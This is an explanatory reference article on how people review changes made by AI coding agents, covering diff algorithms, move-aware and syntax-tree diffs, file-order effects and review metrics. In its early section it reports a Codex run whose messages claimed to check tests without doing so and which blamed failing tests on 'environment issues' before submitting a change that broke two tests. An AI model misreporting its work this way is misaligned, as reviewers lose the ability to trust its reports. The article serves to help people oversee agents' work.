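# Reviewing AI-made changes with diffs, summaries and side-by-side comparisons

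## What a reviewer has to judge, and how a review aid can help or hurt

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to software before it goes into the product. A change here means a proposed edit to existing code, text, data or settings, and the reviewer is the person who accepts or rejects it. Code review grew out of formal inspections, which were meetings where participants with set roles went through code together. Most teams now use a lighter form, in which the reviewer looks at the change on a screen, comments beside particular lines, and approves it or asks for more work.

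Increasingly, agents make the changes that people review. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many actions, such as reading files, editing them and running commands. Agents produce changes faster than people can read them, so reviewers rely on review aids, which show part of a change or a condensed form of it. The most familiar is the diff, which displays the additions, removals and moves between two versions. Others are summaries of what an agent did and screens that show alternative versions side by side. Most of these tools reduce reading by leaving something out. Whether reviewers then catch more or fewer mistakes depends on what is left out and how they use the time they save.

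### One small change, from request to acceptance

*Autonomous coding agents* (2025), an article by a technologist at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes one such change in detail. The dashboard filters in Haiven, an internal Thoughtworks web application, showed the category "client-research" as "Client-Research" and "deliveryManagement" as "DeliveryManagement". The developer asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to change the labels to "Client Research" and "Delivery Management".

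Codex works in a container, a sealed-off environment with a copy of the project inside. According to OpenAI, the agent can read and edit files there and run commands, including tests, but has no internet access once the work begins. The software around the agent records each action in an action log. In the Haiven run, the agent spent the first 17 entries finding and reading the project's instructions. It then searched the code for phrases such as "human readable", ran into the same enormous folder of third-party code three times, and eventually found the style rule that was crudely capitalising the labels. It also found an existing function that did almost what was needed but ignored hyphens. It extended that function, made the dashboard use it, and added a test.

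Codex shows a short message beside each command. The command deserves more trust because it records something that happened, while the message is text the model wrote. One message ended "Let's check tests!", but the developer noted that the agent checked no tests at that step. These messages are part of the self-report, the agent's written account of what it did, along with its final message and the description it attaches to the finished change.

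Automated tests are small programs that run the code and compare the result with an expected one. Codex had trouble running Haiven's tests. By its own account, it had removed configuration files that the test command needed, and it could not reinstall anything without an internet connection. A different command produced output that included failures. In one message Codex attributed these to "case differences", which sounds like a fault in the change itself, but in its closing messages it blamed missing dependencies and "environment issues". It then submitted its work as a pull request, a change sent to a software project for review with a written description. Two tests were failing in the pull request because the change had broken something that worked before. The repair was trivial, and the developer thought the agent would easily have made it if it had known about the problem.

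The hosting service GitHub has its own agent, Copilot. Each of Copilot's commits (saved sets of edits) links to the log of the session that produced it, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that where a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who requested the work does not count, so someone else has to approve the change. It also explains that GitHub's automated workflows do not run on Copilot's changes by default until a person allows them, because they may have access to passwords and other secrets. In many projects these workflows include the tests, so a pull request may show no failed checks only because none have run.

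The reviewer has to judge more than whether the labels now look right. The developer gave the same task to agents six times, using Codex, Google's Jules and Anthropic's Claude Code, and every run seemed to produce a working solution, apart from broken tests. The agents found the existing function in only two runs. In the other four they wrote a new one, which left the project with duplicate code. This duplication is a silent defect, meaning an error that triggers no failed check or other visible warning. Someone reading only the new lines would see a sensible function, because the older one is in a file that the change didn't touch.

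A correct change can still be hard to judge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correctness from "reviewability", which is whether a pull request comes with enough context, evidence and human accountability for a reviewer's effort to be productive. The 239 practitioners surveyed did not reject changes simply because AI wrote them, but they wanted a limited scope, a rationale that fitted the project, evidence beyond passing automated checks, and an identifiable person who would maintain the code after it was merged.

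### Why full reading is giving way

A reviewer could read every line of the Haiven change in a few minutes, but the number and size of such changes make review difficult. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change accepted by a human at Meta grew by 105.9% in a year, measured in significant lines of code. Changes per developer rose by 51% over the same period, and Meta attributes more than 80% of that rise to agents. If both averages describe roughly the same body of work, the lines awaiting review per developer have about tripled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling, and some large groups have had thousands of changes waiting. Meta now lets software approve some low-risk changes without a human reviewer.

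Evidence from public projects is different, though less clear. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). Of these, 61.38% had no recorded review, about 23% had comments from AI reviewers alone, and about 16% had a human visibly involved.

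A maintainer can inspect a change and accept it without leaving a comment, and the data behind the 61% don't distinguish this from accepting a change unseen. The figure also doesn't measure how much worse people treat agents' work than human work. In the projects where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, 71.08% of agents' pull requests had a recorded review, against 65.48% of human-written ones, and people took part at almost the same rate (30.1% and 30.8%). But the kind of participation differed. About 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. The remaining comments don't prove careful reading either, because they include remarks as brief as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

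Review conversations also run slightly longer when a human reviews AI-written code than when a human reviews human-written code. For *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 conversations attached to particular blocks of code in 300 open-source projects. Conversations in which humans reviewed human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds, and those about AI-written code had 11.8% more, or about 0.2 extra rounds per conversation. The comparison used 6,519 conversations about AI-written code and 116,874 about human-written code. The extra rounds don't necessarily mean extra scrutiny. In one exchange from the paper, a reviewer asks an agent to split a change in two, and the agent offers to create the second pull request. When the reviewer asks where it is, the agent replies that it cannot create pull requests directly. That conversation runs to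 16 turns.

The best account of how all this feels to reviewers comes from Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and then, in July and August 2026, surveyed its developers at random, with 2,590 usable responses. Those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding compared the present with the past:

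| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that were too large | 60% | 13% |
| Difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Code that was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Authors who could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| Descriptions that lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

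The last two rows show that descriptions have improved while authors have become less able to explain the work, so a good description is now only weak evidence that a person understands the change. Reviewers have adapted by concentrating more on higher-level matters such as design and intent (71% agreed that they now do this, and 14% disagreed).

Many also use AI to help them review. Among the respondents whom Newman and colleagues asked about their use of AI in review, 79% used it to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which parts of a pull request to look at first. Most thought their reviews had become better and faster. Yet 46% worried, at least half the time, that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, and those who used AI for review reported no less difficulty in keeping up. This does not show that the tools fail, because people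 with heavy workloads may be more likely to use them. The survey also collected only opinions and did not count the defects that reviewers missed. Its respondents came from one company and made up 9% of the people invited, and most of the comparison questions went to only 240 to 320 of them each.

### A simple model of catching a defect

A review aid can help a reviewer catch a defect only if it shows the defect or a sign of it. The reviewer must then look at that spot and recognise that something is wrong.

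catch rate = P(defect is shown) × P(reviewer looks at it, if shown) × P(reviewer recognises it, if looked at)

The catch rate is the share of defective changes that a reviewer recognises as defective. The formula is this reference's own bookkeeping and not a finding from any experiment, and the numbers here are invented:

| Aid | Shown | Looked at | Recognised | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
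| Full diff | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.378 |
| Summary | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.228 |

Reviewers read the summary far more closely than the diff, but they catch only about 23% of defects with it, compared with 38% with the diff. The summary shows only 40% of the defects, so even a perfect reader could catch no more than 40%. For reviewers to catch as many defects as they do with the diff, without reading any better, the summary would have to show about 66% of them.

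The choice of aid also depends on how much time the reviewer has. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours for 60 changes, six of them defective, and needs 30 minutes to review a diff but 10 to review a summary. With diffs, the reviewer can cover 20 changes picked at random, which contain two defective ones on average, and will catch an average of 0.76 defects. With summaries, the reviewer can cover all 60 and will catch an average of 1.37. Summaries are therefore the better choice when most changes would otherwise be approved unread, but diffs are better when there is time to read them.

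Each factor in the formula is conditional on the one before, so the three can be multiplied even if they are not independent. The formula does assume that the aid is the reviewer's only source of information. A reviewer who opens the complete file or runs the program can also find the defect that way, which the formula does not count. An aid that hides nothing can still do harm by making these checks seem unnecessary.

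The Haiven change shows how the last factor can fail. The agent mentioned failing tests in its closing message but attributed the failures to the environment. A reviewer who accepted that explanation would have seen evidence of a defect and dismissed it as a nuisance.

Medical researchers have long distinguished looking from recognising. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes early experiments in which Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never fixed on the nodule. In another 25%, the radiologist looked near it for less than 600 milliseconds, which the experimenters counted as a failure to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked for longer and still made the wrong decision. (The formula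 above counts both of these later failures under recognition.) There is no reason to expect the same percentages in code review, but they show that getting an expert to look at the right place can still leave most of the errors.

### What a test of a review aid should measure

A fair test of a review aid needs to measure the share of errors reviewers catch, their false alarms, the time they take, and whether their confidence matches their accuracy, because a bad aid can look good if any of these is left out.

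The usual way to measure the catch rate is to plant known defects and count how many reviewers find. A rejection alone is weak evidence that the reviewer found the defect, since a suspicious reviewer may reject a faulty change for an unrelated reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment with AI models as the overseers, therefore also records "right-reason" hits, in which the overseer names the actual fault. The proportion of defective items also matters. Brunyé and colleagues cite a visual search experiment in which detection fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of images containing a target dropped from 50% to 1%. If something similar holds for code, a test with defects in half the changes will make both the reviewer and the aid look better than they are.

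A false alarm is the rejection of a sound change. Anyone can reach a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything, so the two rates need reading together, and signal detection theory offers a standard way to do it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work. With H for the catch rate and FA for the false-alarm rate, a reviewer's ability to tell good from bad is

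d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Take a reviewer who catches 60% of defects and wrongly rejects 10% of sound changes: d′ is 1.53. With a new aid the same reviewer catches 80% but wrongly rejects 30%, and d′ falls to 1.37. The catch rate has gone up by 20 points, and the reviewer has become more suspicious without becoming any better at telling the two apart.

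More suspicion may still be the right policy. In the same theory, the best threshold for rejection depends on how common defects are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If nine changes in ten are sound and both mistakes are equally harmful, rejection is the better choice only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely to come from a defective change as from a sound one. If a missed defect is instead nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the evidence only has to be more likely to come from a defective change than from a sound one. In these terms, overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, results from a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes.

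A test that counts every rejection of a change without a planted defect as a false alarm can penalise reviewers for finding real problems. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test of automated checks on AI-written scientific code, with 65 planted defects and 69 control changes that had none. The developers chose as reviewer the AI model that detected the most defects, which also rejected the most controls. But most of the objections to the controls identified real weaknesses in the code or its tests.

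Time is the easiest of the four to record and to misread. It is a burden on the reviewer and a poor measure of the review's quality. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reviewing short Python files. Humans had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Reviewers' eyes rested longer on the labelled passages, by up to 60% for the more complex code. The length of the jumps between resting points, which the experimenters used as a sign of thoroughness, hardly changed. The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not score whether anyone found them, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the extra time improved the reviews.

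Reviewers report their confidence by giving each verdict a probability of being right. Over many verdicts given 80% confidence, about 80% should turn out correct. Suppose reviewers are right 70% of the time with either of two aids, but report an average confidence of 72% with one and 90% with the other. Even if catch rates, false alarms and time were identical, the second aid would be more dangerous, because a reviewer who feels 90% sure has less reason to open the full file or run the tests.

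## How a diff is computed, and what it cannot show

Software computes a diff by comparing two finished versions of a file. The files don't record the order in which the author worked or what the author meant to do, so the software has to find a set of additions and deletions that would turn the old version into the new one. There are usually many such sets, and the one the software chooses determines which lines the reviewer sees marked as changed. A poor choice can hide a defect among marked lines that nobody altered.

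Most code review tools, including GitHub's pull request pages, compare files line by line with an algorithm from 1986, according to Alikhanifard and Tsantalis (2024), who have built an alternative.

### The shortest set of edits

A line diff treats each line as a unit that either matches another line exactly or doesn't match it at all. Suppose a four-line script changes like this:

| Old version | New version |
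|---|---|
| open file | open file |
| read header | check totals |
| check totals | save copy |
| close file | close file |

The diff starts from the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of lines that occurs in both versions in the same order, even if other lines come in between. Here it is "open file", "check totals", "close file". The diff keeps these three lines. Any other line in the old version is a deletion ("read header"), and any other line in the new version is an addition ("save copy"). If the old version has N lines, the new one M, and the longest common subsequence L, the number of edits is

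D = N + M − 2L

which gives 4 + 4 − 6 = 2. Making the common part as long as possible is therefore the same problem as making the list of edits, or edit script, as short as possible.

Myers (1986), in *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations*, finds the shortest edit script between two files by treating them as the sides of a grid, with the old lines across the top and the new lines down the side. The tutorial *The Myers diff algorithm* (2017) draws this grid in full. A step to the right deletes an old line, and a step down adds a new one. A diagonal step keeps a line and is possible only where the old and new lines match. Every path from the top left corner to the bottom right is a valid diff, and the shortest edit script is the path with the fewest steps right and down.

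The algorithm looks for a path with no edits, then one edit, then two, and always follows matching lines as far as they go. In the example it goes like this:

- With no edits, it matches "open file" and gets stuck, because "read header" differs from "check totals".
- With one edit, it has two options. If it deletes "read header", it can go on to match "check totals". If it adds "check totals" instead, nothing further matches.
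- With two edits, it takes the more successful of these paths, adds "save copy", matches "close file" and reaches the end of both versions.

At each stage, the algorithm stores only the furthest-reaching path on each diagonal of the grid, which makes it fast when the versions are similar. In the worst case, the work grows with (N + M) × D, where N and M are the lengths of the two versions and D is the number of edits between them. For two versions of a 10,000-line file that differ by 20 edits, this is about 400,000 steps, while the full grid has 100 million squares.

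Git, the system that most software projects use to store successive versions of their files, then groups nearby edits into "hunks" and prints a few unchanged lines around each. Git's manual gives three lines of context as the usual amount, so edits with up to six unchanged lines between them end up in the same hunk. The example needs only one:

```
@@ -1,4 +1,4 @@
 open file
-read header
 check totals
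+save copy
 close file
```

The top line means that the hunk starts at line 1 and covers four lines in both versions. In a longer file, the reviewer would see only the hunks unless they asked to see the rest.

Two versions of a text often have several equally short diffs between them. Myers's example turns ABCABBA into CBABAC, and these strings share three different four-letter subsequences (CABA, BABA and CBBA). Each gives a correct diff with five edits, and the method does not favour the one that matches the edits actually made.

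The shortest diff can also be misleading. A test in *blame*, an addition to Git proposed by Delpeuch (2025), uses a file containing two functions, f and g. The new version drops f, keeps g unchanged, and adds a function h after it. Each function has eight lines, four of which contain only a curly bracket. Myers's algorithm matches the brackets of f with those of g, the brackets of g with those of h, and the blank line between the functions. This keeps nine lines and needs 16 edits, but it marks all four meaningful lines of g as new, even though they did not change. Keeping g whole would preserve only eight lines and need 18 edits, so the algorithm does not produce that diff.

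Git's histogram method keeps g whole. It counts how often each line occurs and anchors the comparison on a matching stretch that contains rare lines, such as the condition of a loop. It then repeats the process above and below that stretch. Published descriptions of the method disagree, so *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* (2025) reconstructs the procedure from Git's source code. Git falls back on a different algorithm when one bucket of the method's lookup table holds more than 64 elements, so a reviewer who selects histogram doesn't always get it.

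*How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?* (2019) compared the output of the histogram algorithm and Myers's algorithm by hand. Histogram described the change better in 62.6% of 243 code diffs and Myers's algorithm in 16.9%, with no difference in the rest. For 134 diffs of non-code text, such as comments, the two were equally good in 71.6% of cases, and each was better in about half of the remainder. Delpeuch notes that Git's developers have long been interested in making histogram the default, but Git's manual still lists Myers's algorithm as the default.

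Histogram also fails on some changes. *Toward Interactive Optimization of Source Code Differences* (Yagi and Hayashi, 2024) gives an example in which a programmer deleted two methods and added comments to the two that remained. Myers's algorithm matches the new comments with comments from the deleted methods, and histogram doesn't produce a clear diff either. Yagi and Hayashi know of no algorithm that consistently does. They propose letting the reader click on a bad match, after which the software removes that step from the grid and searches again. In simulations on changes from 23 GitHub projects, 92% of the poor diffs could be repaired with fewer than four clicks each. But the simulated reader already had the correct diff and always chose the best click, and no people took part.

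### A moved function with one altered line

Moves cause line diffs the most trouble. Suppose an agent tidies up an online shop's code by moving a five-line function to another file, and alters one of its lines on the way. A line diff shows five deletions and five additions:

```
pricing.py
-def delivery_charge(order):
-    if order.total >= 50:
-        return 0
-    weight = order.weight_kg
-    return 4 + 2 * weight

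delivery.py
+def delivery_charge(order):
+    if order.total > 50:
+        return 0
+    weight = order.weight_kg
+    return 4 + 2 * weight
```

Orders of exactly 50 used to qualify for free delivery and now do not. Tests won't catch this defect unless one covers that amount. The diff shows the altered line but doesn't distinguish it from the four that only moved. The reviewer has to realise that the two blocks are the same function and then compare them line by line, and in a real pull request several other files may separate them.

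A path through the grid never goes back up or to the left, so the lines a diff keeps must come in the same order in both versions. If two blocks in a file swap places, the diff can keep one of them but has to show the other as deleted and added again. If a block moves to another file, the diff cannot match it, because each pair of files has its own grid.

A move-aware diff adds a step. It looks for a deleted block and an added block that are similar enough to be the same code, pairs them, and runs an ordinary diff inside the pair:

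```
delivery_charge: moved from pricing.py to delivery.py
 def delivery_charge(order):
-    if order.total >= 50:
+    if order.total > 50:
         return 0
     weight = order.weight_kg
     return 4 + 2 * weight
```

Git has a limited form of move detection, which is off by default. It still prints all ten lines but gives moved text a different colour, so the two versions of the altered line stand out in the usual colours. Its block mode ignores blocks with fewer than 20 letters and digits. Another setting lets it recognise a moved block whose indentation has changed, if every line has shifted by the same amount.

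In *RAID*, Brito and Valente (2021) tested a fuller version in everyday work. Their tool, RAID, detects refactorings, which are changes to the structure of code that should not change its behaviour, such as moving or renaming a function. Beside each refactoring in GitHub's diff, it adds a button that opens a window with the old and new code aligned. Eight developers at a company that makes software for musical products used RAID for three months in 2020. Of their 325 pull requests, 84 contained refactorings.

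For the 32 moves, the median number of added and deleted lines was 14.5 in GitHub's diff and 2 in RAID's. For 44 extractions, in which a programmer turns part of a function into a separate function, the median was 113 in GitHub's diff and 55 in RAID's. The moves would have been hard to follow by eye, because about 72% went to a different file, and eight of the nine that stayed in the same file moved at least 40 lines, or roughly a screenful.

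These medians describe the display, whether or not anyone opened the window. Developers clicked the button 29% of the times it appeared beside a moved function, and 58% when the function had also been renamed. All eight thought RAID improved on GitHub's diff. But Brito and Valente did not directly measure reviewing effort or count defects caught, so we can't tell from the trial whether anyone would have noticed the missing equals sign.

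Of the 76 moves and extractions the detector reported, 10 were false positives. In an earlier evaluation on Go, the language of all four projects in the trial, it missed about 20% of refactorings. Reviewers see the missed ones as plain deletions and additions. RAID keeps the ordinary diff on the page, which limits the harm from a wrong label. A tool that replaced the diff with a description of the moves would be riskier.

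### Syntax trees, refactorings and blocks

Syntax-tree differencing compares the code's structure. A parser turns each version into a tree in which files contain functions, functions contain statements, and statements contain expressions. The tool then matches nodes in the old tree with nodes in the new one. GumTree, an influential tool of this kind, first works from the top down to find identical branches, then from the bottom up to pair nodes with similar contents.

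The tool derives the edits from the matches. It reports an unmatched node in the new tree as an insertion and an unmatched node in the old tree as a deletion. For two matched nodes, it reports an update if their values differ and a move if their positions differ. If the delivery function had moved within one file, an ideal result would be one move and one update to an operator.

Comparing syntax trees requires a parser for every programming language, and the matching often goes wrong. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis describe a commit in which a programmer replaced two copies of the same code with one shared function. The diff tool GumTree can match each node to only one other, so it matched one copy correctly and the other to unrelated new code. It also compares only one pair of files at a time, so it can't follow a function that moves from one file to another.

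Alikhanifard and Tsantalis's own tool, RefactoringMiner, takes refactorings into account and uses knowledge of the programming language to guide the matching. For example, if a call to a new function has replaced a passage, the tool compares that passage with the function's body. To test the tool, they built a benchmark of 800 bug fixes and 188 refactoring commits in Java. They inspected the output of six tools, combined and corrected it to create a reference set of matches, and called a diff perfect if it agreed completely with the reference.

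| Perfect diffs | Bug fixes | Refactoring commits |
|---|---|---|
| RefactoringMiner, whole statements | 89.4% | 82.4% |
| Five other tools, whole statements | 68–76% | 6–15% |
| RefactoringMiner, including parts of statements | 85.9% | 70.2% |
| GumTree, simple version, including parts of statements | 63.3% | 8.5% |
| GumTree, greedy version, including parts of statements | 18.1% | 4.8% |

The bottom three rows are the relevant ones for a defect like the altered operator, which is only part of a statement. On bug fixes, which tend to be small, most tools match whole statements reasonably well. On refactorings, all but one tool nearly always make at least one error, though it may be a single match in a large commit. Those tools still found 71–76% of the correct statement matches.

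The developers of the winning tool also decided what counted as correct. They found only about 3% of cases debatable and settled these by discussion or a vote in their research group, but outsiders might have judged some cases differently. The benchmark compared syntax-tree tools with each other and left out the line diffs that most reviewers use. It also involved no reviewers, so it did not measure how well they understood changes or how many defects they caught.

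Block-aware differencing tries to get some of the same benefit without a parser. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BDiff*, start from Git's ordinary diff and list all the plausible ways to pair old lines and blocks with new ones. Lines in a block can pair if they are identical or similar enough. Because these pairings overlap, BDiff gives each a cost and looks for the cheapest compatible set. For a block that has moved or been copied, the cost is

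edits / length + (1 − similarity of surroundings) / 10 + distance / 100

where a move starts at two edits and a copy at three, with one more if a line inside has changed. A five-line move with one altered line therefore has a first term of 3/5, or 0.6. An unaltered two-line move has a first term of 2/2, or 1. The formula favours long blocks with few edits, and uses the surroundings and the distance mainly to break ties.

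Five software engineers and five graduate students rated the results of six tools on a scale from 1 to 6. Each rated 60 changes from a pool of 300, half of which contained block moves or copies. BDiff averaged 5.73, an older tool that recognises altered and moved lines 5.04, Git 4.61 and GumTree 4.09. Lu and colleagues also had two language models produce diffs. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, averaged 4.13, and the open model Qwen3-32B averaged 1.53. Raters found that both models sometimes missed edits. This is a worse fault than clumsy grouping, because a reviewer who relies on the diff has no reason to look for an edit it doesn't show.

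These ratings measure how good the diffs looked to people who had a description of each change and didn't have to find any defects. Some raters found BDiff's output confusing when many moves and copies overlapped, and a few thought Git's was easier to take in at a glance. In a separate test on 3,000 files with random edits, BDiff correctly identified only about 83% of block moves and copies.

GumTree scored low even though an earlier study had found its output often easier to understand than a line diff. Three of the five engineers found its results hard to understand, although GumTree follows the structure of the code more closely than a line diff does. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because the changes in their study were more complex and the engineers weren't used to syntax trees.

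If each method works as intended, a reviewer would see the delivery function like this:

| Method | Moved within a file | Moved to another file |
|---|---|---|
| Line diff (Myers or histogram) | Usually five deletions and five additions | Five deletions and five additions |
| Line diff with Git's move colouring | The same lines, with the altered one in the usual colours | The same |
| Syntax-tree diff (GumTree) | A move and an updated operator | A deletion and an insertion |
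| Refactoring-aware diff (RAID, RefactoringMiner) | A move and one altered line | A move and one altered line |
| Block-aware diff (BDiff) | A block move and one altered line | Five deletions and five additions |

A reviewer will probably notice the altered line more often when it is one of two marked lines than when it is one of ten. But none of these studies planted a defect in a moved block and counted how many reviewers found it with each display, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

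### What no text diff contains

Better matching helps only with defects in the text that changed. Suppose the shop's checkout page also tells customers that orders of 50 or more qualify for free delivery. If the owner asks an agent to raise the threshold to 60 and it edits only the function, the diff shows one correct change. The checkout page still says 50, but no matching algorithm can mark that error because the page didn't change. The duplicate function in the Haiven project was a similar case.

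Reading the diff more closely won't reveal such a defect, so the reviewer has to suspect that something is missing and look elsewhere. *How I Review LLM-generated Code* gives this as one developer's reason for opening the changed files in an editor when an AI model wrote the code. The developer usually trusts the diff when a colleague wrote it. The post reports no test of this practice, but the reasoning is sound if a colleague is more likely than a model to have known about the other places and updated them.

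A diff can also leave out unchanged code that the change breaks. If an agent changes a function to return an amount in pence instead of pounds, all the code that calls it may now be wrong by a factor of 100. Those callers don't appear in the diff because their text hasn't changed. Showing more lines of context doesn't help when the callers are in other files.

A text diff also can't show what happens when the program runs. Suppose the delivery function compared the total with a named constant, `FREE_FROM`, which the old and new files defined differently. Moving the function without altering a character would then change what customers pay, but a perfect move-aware diff would report no altered lines. It might hide the problem better than a plain diff would, because a reviewer who sees "moved, no changes" has little reason to read further. Conversely, renaming a widely used variable can alter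 hundreds of lines without changing what the program does. Running both versions on the same inputs can tell these cases apart.

Some changes bring in far more code than the diff shows. One line in a settings file can replace a third-party library with a new version that differs in thousands of places. Git can also nest one project inside another as a submodule. According to Git's manual, the default diff for a submodule shows only the names of the commits at the beginning and end of the range, however much changed in between.

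### What display settings hide

Other omissions come from how a tool displays the diff, and reviewers who know about them can often reverse them. Code-hosting sites collapse very large files and files that the project marks as generated, showing only the file name until the reviewer clicks to see the contents. This saves a lot of pointless reading, but it also hides any edits an agent has made directly to a generated file.

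Many tools can ignore whitespace, which is useful when someone has reindented a file. In Python, however, indentation determines which lines belong to a condition:

```
 if order.is_gift:
     add_wrapping(order)
-    send_receipt(order)
+send_receipt(order)
```

The old version sends a receipt only for gifts, and the new version sends one for every order. The two versions differ only in whitespace, so a diff that ignores whitespace is empty.

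Git's word-by-word display can hide changes when users supply their own pattern for what counts as a word. As documented in the manual, Git ignores everything between the words when it looks for differences. If the pattern covers only letters and digits, the display doesn't show a change from `>= 50` to `> 50`, because the "word" 50 is the same in both versions.

For images, compiled programs and other binary files, Git normally reports only that the two versions differ. It can produce a binary diff, which software can apply but people can't read. Even plain text can contain characters that are invisible or that change the display order of the text around them. Code-hosting platforms now warn about some of these.

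### Prose, spreadsheets and notebooks

Line diffs suit code partly because programmers write short lines that each do one thing. In prose, a whole paragraph is often a single line of the file, so after a one-word correction the diff marks all of it as deleted and added again. If the file breaks its lines at a fixed width, adding a word near the top of a paragraph can shift every break below it, which changes all those lines. Comparing word by word solves both problems and makes small edits easy to see.

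Changes can be hard to judge from a diff because it marks only the edited text, not other text whose meaning depends on it. If an agent changes the definition of "customer" in the first clause of a contract from "any person who buys" to "any business that buys", the diff marks only those few words. Every later clause that uses the term now means something different, but the diff marks none of them. Code has the same problem with constants and shared functions, though a compiler or a test will sometimes catch the problem. In a contract, someone has to reread the clauses to find it.

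Spreadsheets contain both formulas and the values calculated from them. An ordinary Excel file is a compressed archive, which Git treats as binary, so a useful comparison needs a tool that can open the file and compare cells, by either formula or value. Suppose an agent changes `SUM(B2:B40)` to `SUM(B2:B39)`, dropping the last row from a total. A comparison of formulas shows one small edit, which a reviewer could mistake for tidying up. A comparison of values might show hundreds of changed cells on several sheets, without showing which one caused the rest. The reviewer needs the formulas to find the cause and the values to see how much it matters.

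Data analysts use computational notebooks to combine code, results and commentary in one document, and the diff of a notebook can be very long even when nobody has changed the analysis. A Jupyter notebook is a text file, so an ordinary diff works on it, but the file also stores the output of its code, including charts as very long strings of characters. Running the notebook again can alter thousands of these characters. Hiding the outputs makes the diff readable, but also hides any changes in the results. If an agent changes a filter in the first cell from `age >= 18` to `age > 18`, every later average and chart may change while the code that produces them stays the same. The stored results may also not match the code beside them, because an analyst or an agent can edit a cell without running it again.

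## How file order, grouping and folding direct attention

Reviewers can catch different defects in the same diff when two tools lay it out differently. The layout determines which changes a reviewer sees first, which come up when the reviewer is tired, and which stay hidden until someone clicks. In the formula for the catch rate, layout mostly affects whether the reviewer looks at a defect and recognises it, because every layout includes the defect somewhere.

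The widely used review tools GitHub and Gerrit sort changed files alphabetically by path, so a file in a folder called `core` comes before one in `src`, whatever the change is about. Most reviewers begin at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) give two reasons why reviewers might check later files less well. People tend to pay less attention to items late in a sequence, and working memory, which holds the information needed for a task, has a small capacity. By the fifth file, a reviewer may be tired and may have forgotten a detail from the first that would have exposed a mistake.

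### The same defect in the first file and the last

Fregnan and colleagues asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a Java change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each. They planted one defect in the first file and an unrelated one in the last, without telling the participants. For about half the participants, chosen at random, they swapped the two files and renamed them so that the order stayed alphabetical.

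One defect was a corner case. According to the documentation above a function, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but the code tested for `membershipLevel > 2`, so customers at level 2 got none. The other defect was a missing `break` in a list of shipping rates, which made the program apply the default rate after applying the UK rate.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
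|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

For the corner case, the odds of finding the defect (people who found it divided by people who missed it) fell by 64%, from 34/22 to 18/32. Reading the odds as probabilities would exaggerate the effect, because the share of people who found the defect fell by 25 percentage points, or about two fifths.

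The difference for the missing break is smaller but in the same direction, and it could easily be chance (p = 0.346). Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the difference is smaller because a missing break takes less effort to find. A reviewer can spot it as a pattern, whereas finding the corner case requires comparing the code with its documentation. One participant looked for a missing break in every such list out of habit. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it because, with about 50 people in each group, the gap between the two effects could also be chance.

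The first file was on participants' screens for an average of 8.58 minutes, and the last for 6.09 minutes. Time on screen is only a rough measure of reading, but the difference is consistent with later files getting less attention. Afterwards, 72.6% of participants said file position had not affected whether they found the corner case, but they had little basis for judging this because each had seen only one order.

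### Position in project histories

Reviewers' comments in real projects show the same pattern. Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 pull requests in 138 Java projects and found that earlier files received more comments. This held after they allowed for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters, and whether the file was a test, since tests attract fewer comments and tend to come late in the alphabet. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and Kalina, 2023) found more comments on files nearer the top in reviews of changes to IntelliJ IDEA, a large commercial programming tool.

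If reviewers neglect later files, those files might need more repairs afterwards. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for this in 330,343 multi-file pull requests from 182 projects. The rate of later bugs was 56.7% for files in position 1 and 61.5% for files in position 30. The correlation between position and later bugs was 0.022, so position accounts for about 0.05% of the variation. With 756,814 files in the data, even a relationship this weak is statistically significant.

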